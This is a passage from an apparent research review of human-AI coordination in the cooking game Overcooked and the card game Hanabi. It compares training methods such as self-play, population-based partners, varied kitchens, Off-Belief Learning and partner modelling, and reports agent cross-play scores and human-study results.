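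They tested COLE with students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They recruited 148 and kept 130, after removing those who left questionnaires incomplete or gave zero for everything. Each student played ten one-minute games, half with COLE and half with one of four rivals. Afterwards they compared the two partners on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 a complete preference for COLE:

| Rival | Preference for COLE |
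|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.85 |
| Population-based training | 0.70 |
| MEP | 0.68 |

COLE also scored higher than the rival agents in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Oddly, FCP did worse in this comparison than population-based training, which lacks FCP's deliberate mix of skill levels. Each rival agent played with only about 32 students, and Li and colleagues trained their own versions of these agents, so their ranking may not be reliable.

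In Coordination Ring, MEP did slightly better with people than COLE did. Recordings of the games showed that MEP always walked anticlockwise, which people quickly noticed and adapted to. COLE changed its route to suit the situation and got into more conflicts. A rigid habit can therefore help an agent work with people if it is easy to spot and work around, but a test with a human proxy that cannot adapt would not show this benefit.

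The frozen partners in these populations can't adapt to the agent either. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training in layers. They wrote simple fixed policies by hand, trained a set of partners to adapt to those policies, froze what the partners had learned, then trained the final agent with these adaptive partners. They used a version of Overcooked in which two players have to settle on one of three salads without talking. In a test with 25 people, the agent succeeded more often than the agents it was compared with, and people found it more responsive. Each pair played several games in a row, so the result is better evidence about adapting over time than about the first game.

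### One partner and many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested training on arbitrary kitchens, and six years later Jha and colleagues did essentially that. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent only in self-play but changes the environment from one episode to the next. CEC maximises E_m[ J(π, π, m) ], where m is a randomly drawn environment and the same agent, π, plays in both seats.

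They first tried it on the green-square game, Dual Destination, in which two players have to stand on different squares. Ordinary self-play agents failed with partners from other training runs, which might have learned the opposite convention. An FCP agent did better with new partners because it had practised with both conventions, but it failed when the squares moved. For CEC, the researchers shuffled the squares and the players' starting positions in every episode and never used the original arrangement.

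Separately trained CEC agents scored 0.931 when tested together on the original arrangement, where an ideal pair scores 0.955. That is about 186 points, compared with the ideal 191. Because the squares could be anywhere, a rule like "red goes up" is useless, and the agents have to learn a rule about the squares and the other player. Agents from different runs seem more likely to arrive at compatible versions of such a rule.

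The benefit shrank when the game had more solutions. In another version, the players could score on two green squares or on two pink ones, which gave four equally good ways to coordinate. In the fixed arrangement, CEC no longer came close to solving the game with new partners, though it scored 0.404, compared with 0.251 for FCP and 0.083 for ordinary self-play.

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates Overcooked kitchens. It starts with the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, removes everything else, and puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter in places the cooks can reach. It then adds extra items and sometimes rotates the kitchen 90 degrees. The program can make up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard kitchens from training to use them as tests.

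In cross-play on those five kitchens, CEC outscored agents that had trained in them. On another 100 new kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero. They had apparently learned sequences of moves for one kitchen, such as going to the third cell from the left, rather than the general task of cooking and delivering soup.

### The test with 80 people

E3T was the strongest rival in the human test that followed. It comes from Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, who wanted varied practice partners without the cost of training a population. The agent practises with a noisy copy of itself, whose policy is a mixture:

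partner's policy = (1 − ε) × agent's own policy + ε × random actions

Jha and colleagues set ε to 0.5, which makes half the mixture random. The partner can therefore make soup but often acts unexpectedly. Yan and colleagues also added a network that predicts the partner's next action from what has happened so far, and the agent uses this prediction to choose its own action.

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. Each person played 200-step games with several kinds of agent in random order and rated each partner on seven questions, such as how well it adapted and how often it got in the way. The IPPO, FCP and E3T agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested, but CEC had not. The study also included a version of CEC fine-tuned with some extra self-play in the test kitchen.

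Both versions of CEC scored higher with people than IPPO and FCP did. The researchers report a significance test only for CEC's lead over FCP (p < 0.001). E3T scored highest, but people rated CEC above E3T and found CEC the most adaptable and least frustrating partner. The fine-tuned version of CEC had significantly higher ratings than E3T (p < 0.01).

CEC also had the fewest collisions with people. Jha and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why it scored lower than E3T. An agent that gets out of the way and follows a person's plan will lose points if the plan is poor. E3T may have focused more on scoring, and it was already familiar with the kitchen.

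People also played with IPPO and FCP agents trained in a different kitchen. These agents did badly, and people rated them the most frustrating of all. Training with a population of partners did not prepare FCP for a new kitchen.

### Combining varied partners and varied kitchens

The first attempt to combine the two kinds of variety failed. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partner to CEC, the average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The agent learned much more slowly, and the researchers suspected it needed a larger network and longer training.

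Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a combination that worked, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first trained six partners by CEC and saved early, middle and late versions of each, as in FCP, for a population of 18. A new agent then trained with these partners across the generated kitchens.

They also gave the new agent a second task, which was to predict the next state of the game from its memory of the episode so far and its own action. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with an onion. To predict how many onions the pot will hold one step later, the network has to anticipate whether the partner will drop the onion in and know how pots work. The task therefore encourages the memory to keep information about both the partner and the kitchen.

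The full objective is to maximise

E_{m,p}[ J(π, p, m) ] − λL

where m is a random kitchen, p is a random partner, and L is the average of −ln P(next state), with P the probability the network gave to the state that followed. A confident, correct prediction makes L small. The weight λ, which they set to 1,000, determines how much prediction counts compared with the score.

The methods vary training in different ways:

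| Method | Practice partner | Kitchens | What the agent also learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play (IPPO) | Itself | One | Nothing |
| FCP | Frozen agents of varied skill | One | Nothing |
| E3T | A noisy copy of itself | One | The partner's next action |
| CEC | Itself | Many | Nothing |
| CECP | Frozen agents of varied skill | Many | The next state of the game |

### The test with 73 people

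Zhang and colleagues tested six training methods with human partners: CECP, CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE. CoMeDi also builds a varied population, while PACE gives an agent an extra reward for identifying which partner it is playing with. The researchers assigned each of 73 people to the Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit layout, where they played one 200-step game with an agent from each method, in random order. Each game's agent came from a pool of eight training runs, so the results did not depend on a single run.

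CECP scored significantly higher than every other method, although it had never trained in either kitchen. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said that it got in their way less. PACE scored below CECP, although it had trained in the test kitchen and had an explicit incentive to identify its partner. The two methods also trained in different kitchens and with different partners, so PACE's lower score does not show that identifying partners is useless.

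E3T, which had outscored CEC in the test with 80 people, was not among the six methods, so it is unclear whether CECP or E3T would score higher with people in a kitchen E3T was trained in. In an unfamiliar kitchen, CECP would almost certainly score higher, since E3T scored zero in the 100 new kitchens even with other agents.

It is also unclear which part of CECP helped it work with people, because it adds both varied partners and the prediction task to CEC. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores throughout training, but the researchers did not test that version with people. They also did not report a version of CEC with the prediction task but without varied partners.

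CECP's partners were about as varied as FCP's and less varied than MEP's or CoMeDi's. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of each population disagreed about what to do in the same situation, with zero meaning complete agreement. Across the five standard kitchens, the average was 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. CECP's advantage probably comes from training with a moderately varied set of partners in a very large number of kitchens.

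There is some evidence that the agent adjusts to its partner's skill. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's memory, but not from CEC's, whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the nearer pot needed two onions and the farther pot needed one. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer pot and leave the rest to the partner. With a beginner, it more often walked to the farther pot to make sure that at least one soup started cooking.

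The researchers applied the same classifier to games with people. The people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but the relationship was weak. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its memory seems to track general skill rather than what a particular partner intends.

### Does self-play fail with people?

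In three human studies, ordinary self-play agents trained in one kitchen scored lower than the best alternatives. CEC's results show that self-play alone does not explain the lower scores. CEC and the IPPO agents in the 80-person test used the same learning algorithm, network design and number of training steps, and both trained only with themselves. But CEC trained in a wider variety of kitchens, and it did better with people although only the IPPO agents had practised in the test kitchens.

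This supports Gessler and colleagues' view, based on their tests with agents, that many failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations. Even E3T, the highest scorer in that study, trains with a copy of itself and gets its variety from random actions, without human data or a population of partners.

However, varied environments do not remove conventions. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a foraging game in which two agents score only while both stand on the same one of two goals. They moved the goals during training and kept some positions for testing. CEC agents coped well with the new positions when paired with their training partners, but their scores fell with new partners. When both the partners and the positions were new, CEC got only about half of CECP's score.

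Moving the goals makes "always go left" a bad rule, but pairs can still learn different rules. For example, one pair could learn to meet at the goal nearer the first player, and another pair at the goal nearer the second. Both rules work wherever the goals are, but players from different pairs may head for different goals. The CEC agents in CECP's partner population also had clashing habits in Overcooked. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise.

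Self-play in enough different kitchens can therefore produce a good partner for people, and in the 80-person test it produced a better one than FCP's population did. The claim that self-play fails with people is too broad. Self-play is less reliable when several general rules work equally well, and practice with varied partners helps in those cases. The evidence for that limit comes mainly from agents, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the foraging game with people. A person who saw the agent heading for one goal might follow it.

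## In the card game Hanabi, can people and trained agents read each other's hints?

Hanabi players learn about each other's plans mostly from short hints, whereas in Overcooked a person can see where the agent is walking. An agent's private conventions can therefore disrupt coordination much more in Hanabi. The evidence suggests that people can play well with trained agents whose hints mean roughly what an experienced player would expect, though each side still misses some of the other's conventions.

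### The rules and the meaning of a hint

The two-player game uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players try to build a stack of each colour in order from 1 to 5, and they score a point per card, up to 25. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. Discarding a card or successfully playing a 5 restores a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and in most research a team that loses all three scores zero.

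Hint tokens are too scarce for players to tell each other the colour and number of every card, so good players make hints carry extra meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, give the example of two players who have agreed to point out a card's colour only if the card can be played. A green hint then means "this card is green, and you should play it". The colour is grounded information, which is true whatever the partner intended, but the advice to play the card depends on the convention.

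Agents trained by self-play invent conventions that no person would guess. One possible code, described in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, uses a blue hint to mean "play your leftmost card". Here is an invented hand that shows the effect. The red stack has reached 2, the other four stacks have reached 1, and a person holds these cards:

| Position | 1 (left) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
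|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | red 3 | yellow 5 | green 4 | blue 4 | white 3 |
| Can be played now | yes | no | no | no | no |

The agent sees that the person's leftmost card, a red 3, can be played, and gives a blue hint. Its training partner would respond by playing that card and scoring a point. The person learns only that the fourth card is blue, assumes the agent pointed it out because it can be played, and plays it. The blue stack needs a 2, so the team loses a life and one of its two blue 4s. A more cautious person would keep the card, but the hint would still be wasted.

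The code also makes the agent misread the person's hints. If the person gives a blue hint so that the agent will play a blue 2, the agent plays its leftmost card instead.

### How Off-Belief Learning prevents private codes

Other-Play, which shuffles the card colours during training, blocks only codes that depend on a particular colour. Off-Belief Learning removes the incentive to form any private code. The agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed baseline policy, but it plans as if from now on both players will follow the policy it is learning.

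Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) explains the method with a small game. Alice draws a red or blue card, and Bob has to guess its colour. Both win $5 if he is right. Alice can send him the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. Training goes through these steps:

1. **Fix the baseline.** The usual choice is a policy that picks every action at random.
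2. **Interpret the past.** Alice sends a 1. A random player would send 1 equally often with either colour, so Bob still considers red and blue equally likely, whatever Alice meant.
3. **Work out what each action is worth.** After a number, Bob is right half the time, which is worth $2.50 on average. If Alice shows him the card, he is always right, which is worth $5 − $1 = $4.
4. **Improve the policy.** Alice learns to show the card.

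Suppose Alice happens to start sending 1 to mean blue. In ordinary self-play, Bob would notice the pattern and they would both come to use the code. Here he ignores it, so Alice gains nothing by continuing.

The agent must not expect its partner's future moves to be random as well. If Alice thought that Bob would guess at random even after seeing the card, showing it would lower her expected winnings from $2.50 to $1.50. Hu and colleagues tested this in a similar game, in which showing the card loses 5 points, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong guess loses 10. Agents that expected a random partner took a small guaranteed reward instead. Self-play agents from different runs scored +10 or −10 together, depending on whether their codes matched. Off-Belief agents scored +5 with every partner.

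In Hanabi, the player's own hand is hidden. For each possible hand h, let P(h) be its probability given the cards in view and the literal content of the hints. The agent's belief is

B(h) ∝ P(h) × P(partner's choices | h, baseline)

and the value of an action a is the average

Q(a) = Σ B(h) × V(h, a)

where V(h, a) is the expected score if the hand is h, the agent does a, and both players then follow the new policy. With a random baseline, the second factor in B(h) is almost the same for every hand, so only the literal facts count. (It varies slightly because the hand affects which hints are legal.)

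There are too many possible hands to sum over, so the researchers first train a network on games played by the baseline to guess the hidden hand. At each step, the agent draws a possible hand from this network, simulates its own move and its partner's reply, and learns from the result.

Hu and colleagues proved that the calculation has exactly one solution for a given baseline and a fixed amount of randomness in the policy, so separate training runs should reach the same policy. The proof applies to games where players take turns. If two players must pick the same lever at the same time, there are no earlier actions to interpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play.

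### Building conventions in levels

Agents trained with a random baseline are called level 1. They make poor use of hints because they don't account for a partner's reason for pointing out a card, and there usually is one. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure with level 1 as the new baseline. Level-1 players tend to give hints about useful cards, so a level-2 agent can infer that a card its partner points out is probably useful. Level 3 uses level 2 as its baseline, and so on. The agents develop conventions, but these should be much the same in every training run.

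The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The human clone is a network that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate people's moves in games from an online board game site.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
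| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores almost 21 points without conventions, and in more than 60% of its plays it has enough information to identify both the colour and the number of the card.

Level 4 loses only a third of a point when its partner comes from another training run, but more than 7 points with the human clone. Some of that loss is due to the clone's own weak play, as it averaged only 17.46 with copies of itself in the three-player game. Other-Play scored only 2 points less than level 4 in cross-play, but about half as much as level 4 with the clone.

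The clone is not a reliable substitute for people, though, since an Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 in the earlier human test.

### Two studies with live people

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people to play with two agents. One was trained with Other-Play, the method with the best published cross-play score at the time. The other, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and the researchers varied the order.

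Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt it understood them better, and considered it the better player. Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

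Three participants reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

Experienced players judged Other-Play most harshly, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. They also note that a person would have to watch Other-Play for a long time to learn its remaining private codes.

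A larger study by the same group suggests that people don't dislike learned agents in general. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) recruited 241 people and tested eight agents, including levels 1, 2 and 4 of Off-Belief Learning. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each was practice. The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. Other-Play and SmartBot had similar ratings this time, perhaps because most volunteers in the first study considered themselves experienced.

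The second study also compared these ratings with scores. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the agents' ratings had almost no correlation with their average scores with other kinds of agent (r = 0.05). The ratings correlated only weakly with the scores that people achieved with the agents (r = 0.20).

Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered to people. Participants could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. Of the presses after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable.

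### A challenge with artificial human partners

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, offer a standard set of human proxies that other researchers can use to test their agents. They started with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a site whose players follow a published collection of conventions.

They first trained networks to copy these games. The clones often failed in situations missing from the recordings. In two-player games with copies of themselves, they scored zero 11% to 18% of the time, and in three-player games 66% to 76% of the time. The researchers then improved them through IPPO self-play while penalising any departure from human habits. The training minimises

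(1 − λ) × (IPPO's usual loss) + λ × D

where D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the original clone's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After this, all the proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

The researchers checked that the proxies still played like people by comparing them with recorded human games held back from training. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the original clones. The human move was among the proxies' four most likely choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. These checks show that the proxies resemble the site's players in ordinary human games. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the final test would be games between proxies and people, which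 they have not run.

Anyone entering the challenge gets 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games for training, but no access to the proxies until the final test. These are the average scores with the proxies:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
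| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| IPPO | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone only | small set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Clone improved by self-play | small set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Agent that practised with a clone | small set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Agent that practised with a clone | full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Proxies with each other | full set | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In the two-player game, Off-Belief Learning, which used no human games, beat every method that used the small set. With the full set, an agent that practised with a clone did better, so human data can help if there is enough of it. However, that agent had an advantage, because its practice partner had learned from the same games as the proxies and may have shared their quirks.

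Fictitious Co-Play, which worked well with people in Overcooked, scored 7 points lower than Off-Belief Learning. Its practice partners evidently didn't cover the conventions of hanab.live, though the researchers trained only one such agent.

The level-4 score was also about 4 points higher than with the clone in the 2021 study. The new proxies are stronger players and come from a different website, so the choice of proxy can affect scores as much as many improvements in training do.

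Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 points in the two-player game, and 9.91 when its instructions described the human conventions. The best later models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), including OpenAI's o3, did better and reached the lower quartile of human scores, but they played with copies of themselves.

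### The convention gap

A low score shows that two players failed to coordinate, but not which hints they misunderstood. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much better players do than one would predict from the literal content of the hints.

In the invented hand above, suppose the only other blue card in view is the 1 on the table. Nine blue cards are then unaccounted for, and two of them are 2s. Taken literally, the blue hint gives the person's card a 7/9, or 78%, chance of failing. If players made 100 plays like this and only 10 failed, their convention gap would be 78 − 10 = 68 percentage points. In general,

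convention gap = average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate

The researchers calculate the first term exactly. For every card played, they consider all the hands that fit the hints and the visible cards, and weight each hand by the number of ways the deck could have produced it.

They proved that the gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what is visible in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A gap in fair games therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. It does not prove that the two share a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards also produces a gap.

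The table compares human pairs from hanab.live, people playing with three rule-based programs, and pairs of Off-Belief agents. In the middle three rows, only the person's plays count.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
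| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-Belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Full and Intentional choose hints according to what they want the person to do, while Outer gives informative hints without considering this. People took similar risks with all three programs, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer. Two enthusiasts made over half of the human plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different partners.

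People also seem to have inferred instructions that the rule-based programs had not given. In human pairs, cards that no hint had pointed to had a 68.5% chance of failing when played, based on the literal meaning of the hints, but only 22.3% of these plays failed. When people played with the programs, the chance on the same basis was 72.2%, and 84.3% of the plays failed. People were probably following human conventions that the programs did not share.

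### Where human and agent conventions differ

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. The most important convention is the same for level-5 agents and human players, who both often play a card at once when a partner points out its colour. The gap for these plays is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. The Off-Belief agents learned this convention without any human data.

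The biggest difference is in hints that point to one card but are about another. For example, a partner may point out a 3 when no stack has reached 2. The 3 can't be played yet, so the hint may mean that the player holds the missing 2 in a slot both players know to use. The hanab.live community teaches a convention of this kind, called the finesse. When people played a card straight after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5. These plays made up 2.6% of human plays and 0.3% of level 5's.

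More training levels may not remove this difference. Each level still builds on what a fixed baseline would have meant by a hint, and Fukushima and Puphal suggest that such a hierarchy may be unable to express a finesse. The human games come from a community that studies conventions, and many people outside it don't use the finesse either. Level-5 pairs averaged 24.16 points and human pairs 18.52, so a larger gap does not mean better play.

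An agent can also read too much into a hint. When a level-5 agent played a card immediately after a colour hint, the play failed about 1% of the time if the hint came from another level-5 agent, but 13.3% of the time if it came from a level-1 agent, because level 1 does not reserve colour hints for playable cards. The level-5 and level-1 agents averaged 19.33 points together, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with a copy of itself. A level-5 agent might similarly misread hints from a person who knows the rules but not the conventions, though neither study paired Off-Belief agents with people.

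## Does explicit modelling of the partner help when the partner is a person?

An agent that worked out how each person plays might avoid misreading a beginner's hints in Hanabi. Researchers have tested this kind of modelling with live people in four studies of cooking games. In three, agents that inferred something about the person scored higher than the agents they were compared with. In the fourth, switching the inference on made no measurable difference to the score.

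### Working out the partner's next job

The clearest positive result comes from Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*. They built two artificial cooks for a game modelled on Overcooked. Neither cook learns by trial and error. Both plan from the rules, by giving each available job a value R (10 for picking up an ingredient, 20 for chopping it, 40 for cooking, 50 for scooping out the soup and 100 for serving it) and subtracting 1 for every step they would have to walk. If c is the walking cost, a cook chooses job g in state s with probability

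P(g | s) ∝ exp[ 0.5 × (R(g) − c(g, s)) ]

so it usually picks the most valuable job.

One of the cooks also infers which job its partner is doing. It takes the partner's last action, a, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | a, s) = P(a | g, s) P(g | s) / Σ P(a | g′, s) P(g′ | s)

The sum runs over all the jobs g′. For this calculation, the cook treats every job as equally likely beforehand. It simulates each job a hundred times, counts how often a partner doing that job takes the observed action, and adds one to every count so that no action has zero probability.

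Here is an example with invented numbers. The partner steps left. In the simulations, a cook going for an onion steps left 90 times, a cook going to chop one steps left 40 times, and a cook serving soup never does. Adding one to each count gives 91, 41 and 1, or probabilities of 68%, 31% and 1% for the three jobs. The agent concludes that its partner is probably fetching the onion. If the agent had planned to fetch the same onion, it compares the job's value to each of them. The job is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the agent, which is six steps away, and 10 − 3 = 7 to the partner, who is three steps away, so the agent drops the job and plans another.

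Lim and colleagues recruited 111 people. Of these, 27 played with the plain planner, 28 played with the planner that made inferences, and the other 56 played in pairs without talking or gesturing. Everyone played five kitchens in random order, for 500 steps each. A soup earned 150 points if a player served it as soon as the order appeared, and one point less for each step of delay.

Teams that included a person scored about 122 points more per kitchen with the planner that made inferences about its partner than with the plain planner (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). Pairs of people scored highest. In games without people, adding inference to one planner raised the score by 27 points when its partner was a plain planner and by 61 when its partner also made inferences. The relative benefit was largest in kitchens with long walks between jobs, where two cooks waste the most time if they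 both set off for the same onion.

This is good evidence that people benefit when an agent avoids duplicating their work. But the plain planner was a weak baseline, because it ignored what its partner was about to do. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could learn to avoid some of that duplication just from observing where its partner is.

### Recognising a style of play

A person's next job can change every few seconds, while their general style may last much longer. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that tries to identify the style. Its training and use go through these steps:

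1. **Collect games.** The researchers record games between artificial cooks with different habits. For the human test, they used 24 cooks trained with extra rewards or penalties for jobs such as chopping or washing plates.
2. **Summarise the players.** A network compresses 50 steps of a cook's play into eight numbers, from which it has to predict the cook's next 50 actions.
3. **Find the styles.** A clustering algorithm groups similar summaries together, and each group counts as one style.
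4. **Practise.** The network generates partners in each style. The agent trains with them by IPPO and learns, for each style, which actions to favour and which to avoid.
5. **Identify the style during play.** The agent compares the partner's actions with what each style would predict, and follows the responses it learned for the best match.

For the last step, the agent gives every style a weight. Let p be the probability that a style gave to the partner's actual action, and let K be the number of styles. The new weight of style c is

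(1 − α) × w_c p_c^η / Σ w_k p_k^η + α / K

The researchers set η to 0.2 and α to 0.4. If two styles start with equal weights and gave the partner's action probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights become 0.52 and 0.48. This small difference is enough to determine how the agent responds, because it always acts on the style with the largest weight. The formula also shares out 40% of the total weight equally among the styles at every step, so old evidence fades within a few steps. This lets the agent follow a person who changes their approach halfway through a game.

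The researchers compared TALENTS with two agents that make no explicit guess about style. GAMMA also practises with generated partners, but learns a single policy for all of them. The other was a plain best response, trained directly with the original cooks. They recruited 119 people, who each played three four-minute games in one kitchen, one with each agent, in random order. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both rivals. People also rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response. (The published statistics suggest that about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings remained after the researchers removed inactive players and careless answers.)

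With 12 new artificial partners, the average scores were:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The plain best response almost matched TALENTS in Ring and beat it in Forced Coordination. The researchers suspect that many of the generated partners were unskilled. Neither cook can make soup alone in Forced Coordination, so an agent that practises with unskilled partners there rarely gets a reward to learn from.

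The human result supports TALENTS as a whole, but doesn't show how much guessing the partner's style contributed, because TALENTS also differs from GAMMA in how it draws its practice partners and in learning separate responses for each style. A sharper test would keep the trained agent but make it choose styles at random.

Ni and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but only with artificial partners. They grouped practice partners by how well they played with one another. The similarity of two pairs is their total score after swapping partners, divided by their total score before the swap. If two pairs score 200 and 180 before the swap, and 150 and 116 after it, their similarity is 266 / 380 = 0.70. They then trained one specialist agent for each group.

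The method chooses a specialist during a game using networks that predict the partner's intentions. One general network is trained on all the groups, and each of the others on a single group. For each group, the method adds up the differences between the predictions of that group's network and those of the general network, then picks the specialist for the group with the smallest total. At the start of a game, when it has no evidence, it picks a specialist at random.

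The method was tested in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten new agents. It matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. Removing the selection step lowered the average score, so the predictions helped as well as the specialists.

It is less clear that the networks needed to represent intentions. The full version predicts 44 intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. When the researchers replaced these with the game's six basic actions, such as moving left, the average score fell only slightly. Predicting a partner's basic actions may therefore be nearly enough to choose the right specialist.

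An agent can also identify its partner and still play badly. In a separate test of TALENTS with artificial partners, PACE, which is rewarded for identifying its partner, averaged 313 points, while the plain best response averaged 344. E3T, which predicts only the partner's next action, averaged 549, not far below TALENTS at 606.

### Language models that describe their partner

Large language models can write their inferences about a partner in words, and researchers have tested two such agents with people. The first, *DPMT*, uses a large model to infer three things in turn from a text description of the game: what the person knows about the recipes and tools, their style (for example, whether they prefer to finish whole orders alone), and what they intend to do next. A smaller, faster model uses these conclusions to choose among 21 actions, such as cooking a particular soup.

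The researchers tested the agent with and without this reasoning. They also included HLAgent, an earlier language-model agent. These are the average scores from five games per kitchen with a person who followed a fixed strategy:

| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPMT | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| DPMT without reasoning about the partner | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 |

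In a second experiment, 30 people played 90-second games however they liked, with the agents in random order. DPMT again had the highest average score in all three kitchens. People rated it just over 4 out of 5, compared with about 3 for HLAgent and about 2 for the version of DPMT without the reasoning.

The gap between the two versions of DPMT probably exaggerates the value of modelling the partner. The version without the partner-modelling module scored far below HLAgent, so removing the module seems to have made the agent worse at basic cooking. The module also gives the agent access to the large model and to information about recipes, orders and tools, and without it the small model appears to act alone. HLAgent is a more capable baseline, but it differs from DPMT in other ways, and its designers built it to take spoken or written commands, which this experiment did not allow.

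In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test, because their agent could cook competently without its theory-of-mind module. The players made burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen. A fixed program handled the agent's routine decisions, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, adjusted them. When the module was on, the model also reviewed the game every 75 steps, up to six times in a 500-step game, and wrote a short description of the person's habits with advice on how to adapt.

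The study included 68 people after exclusions. Each played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing how they differed. The researchers also divided people into four groups according to who could send messages. The table gives the average of each person's best score out of three games.

| Who could send messages | People | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
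| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Turning the module on made no significant difference in any comparison. Across all 68 people, the average score was 0.2 points lower with the module on. The spread of the scores suggests that the study would probably have detected a gain of more than about 8 points, so the results are compatible with a small benefit but not with one as large as that in DPMT.

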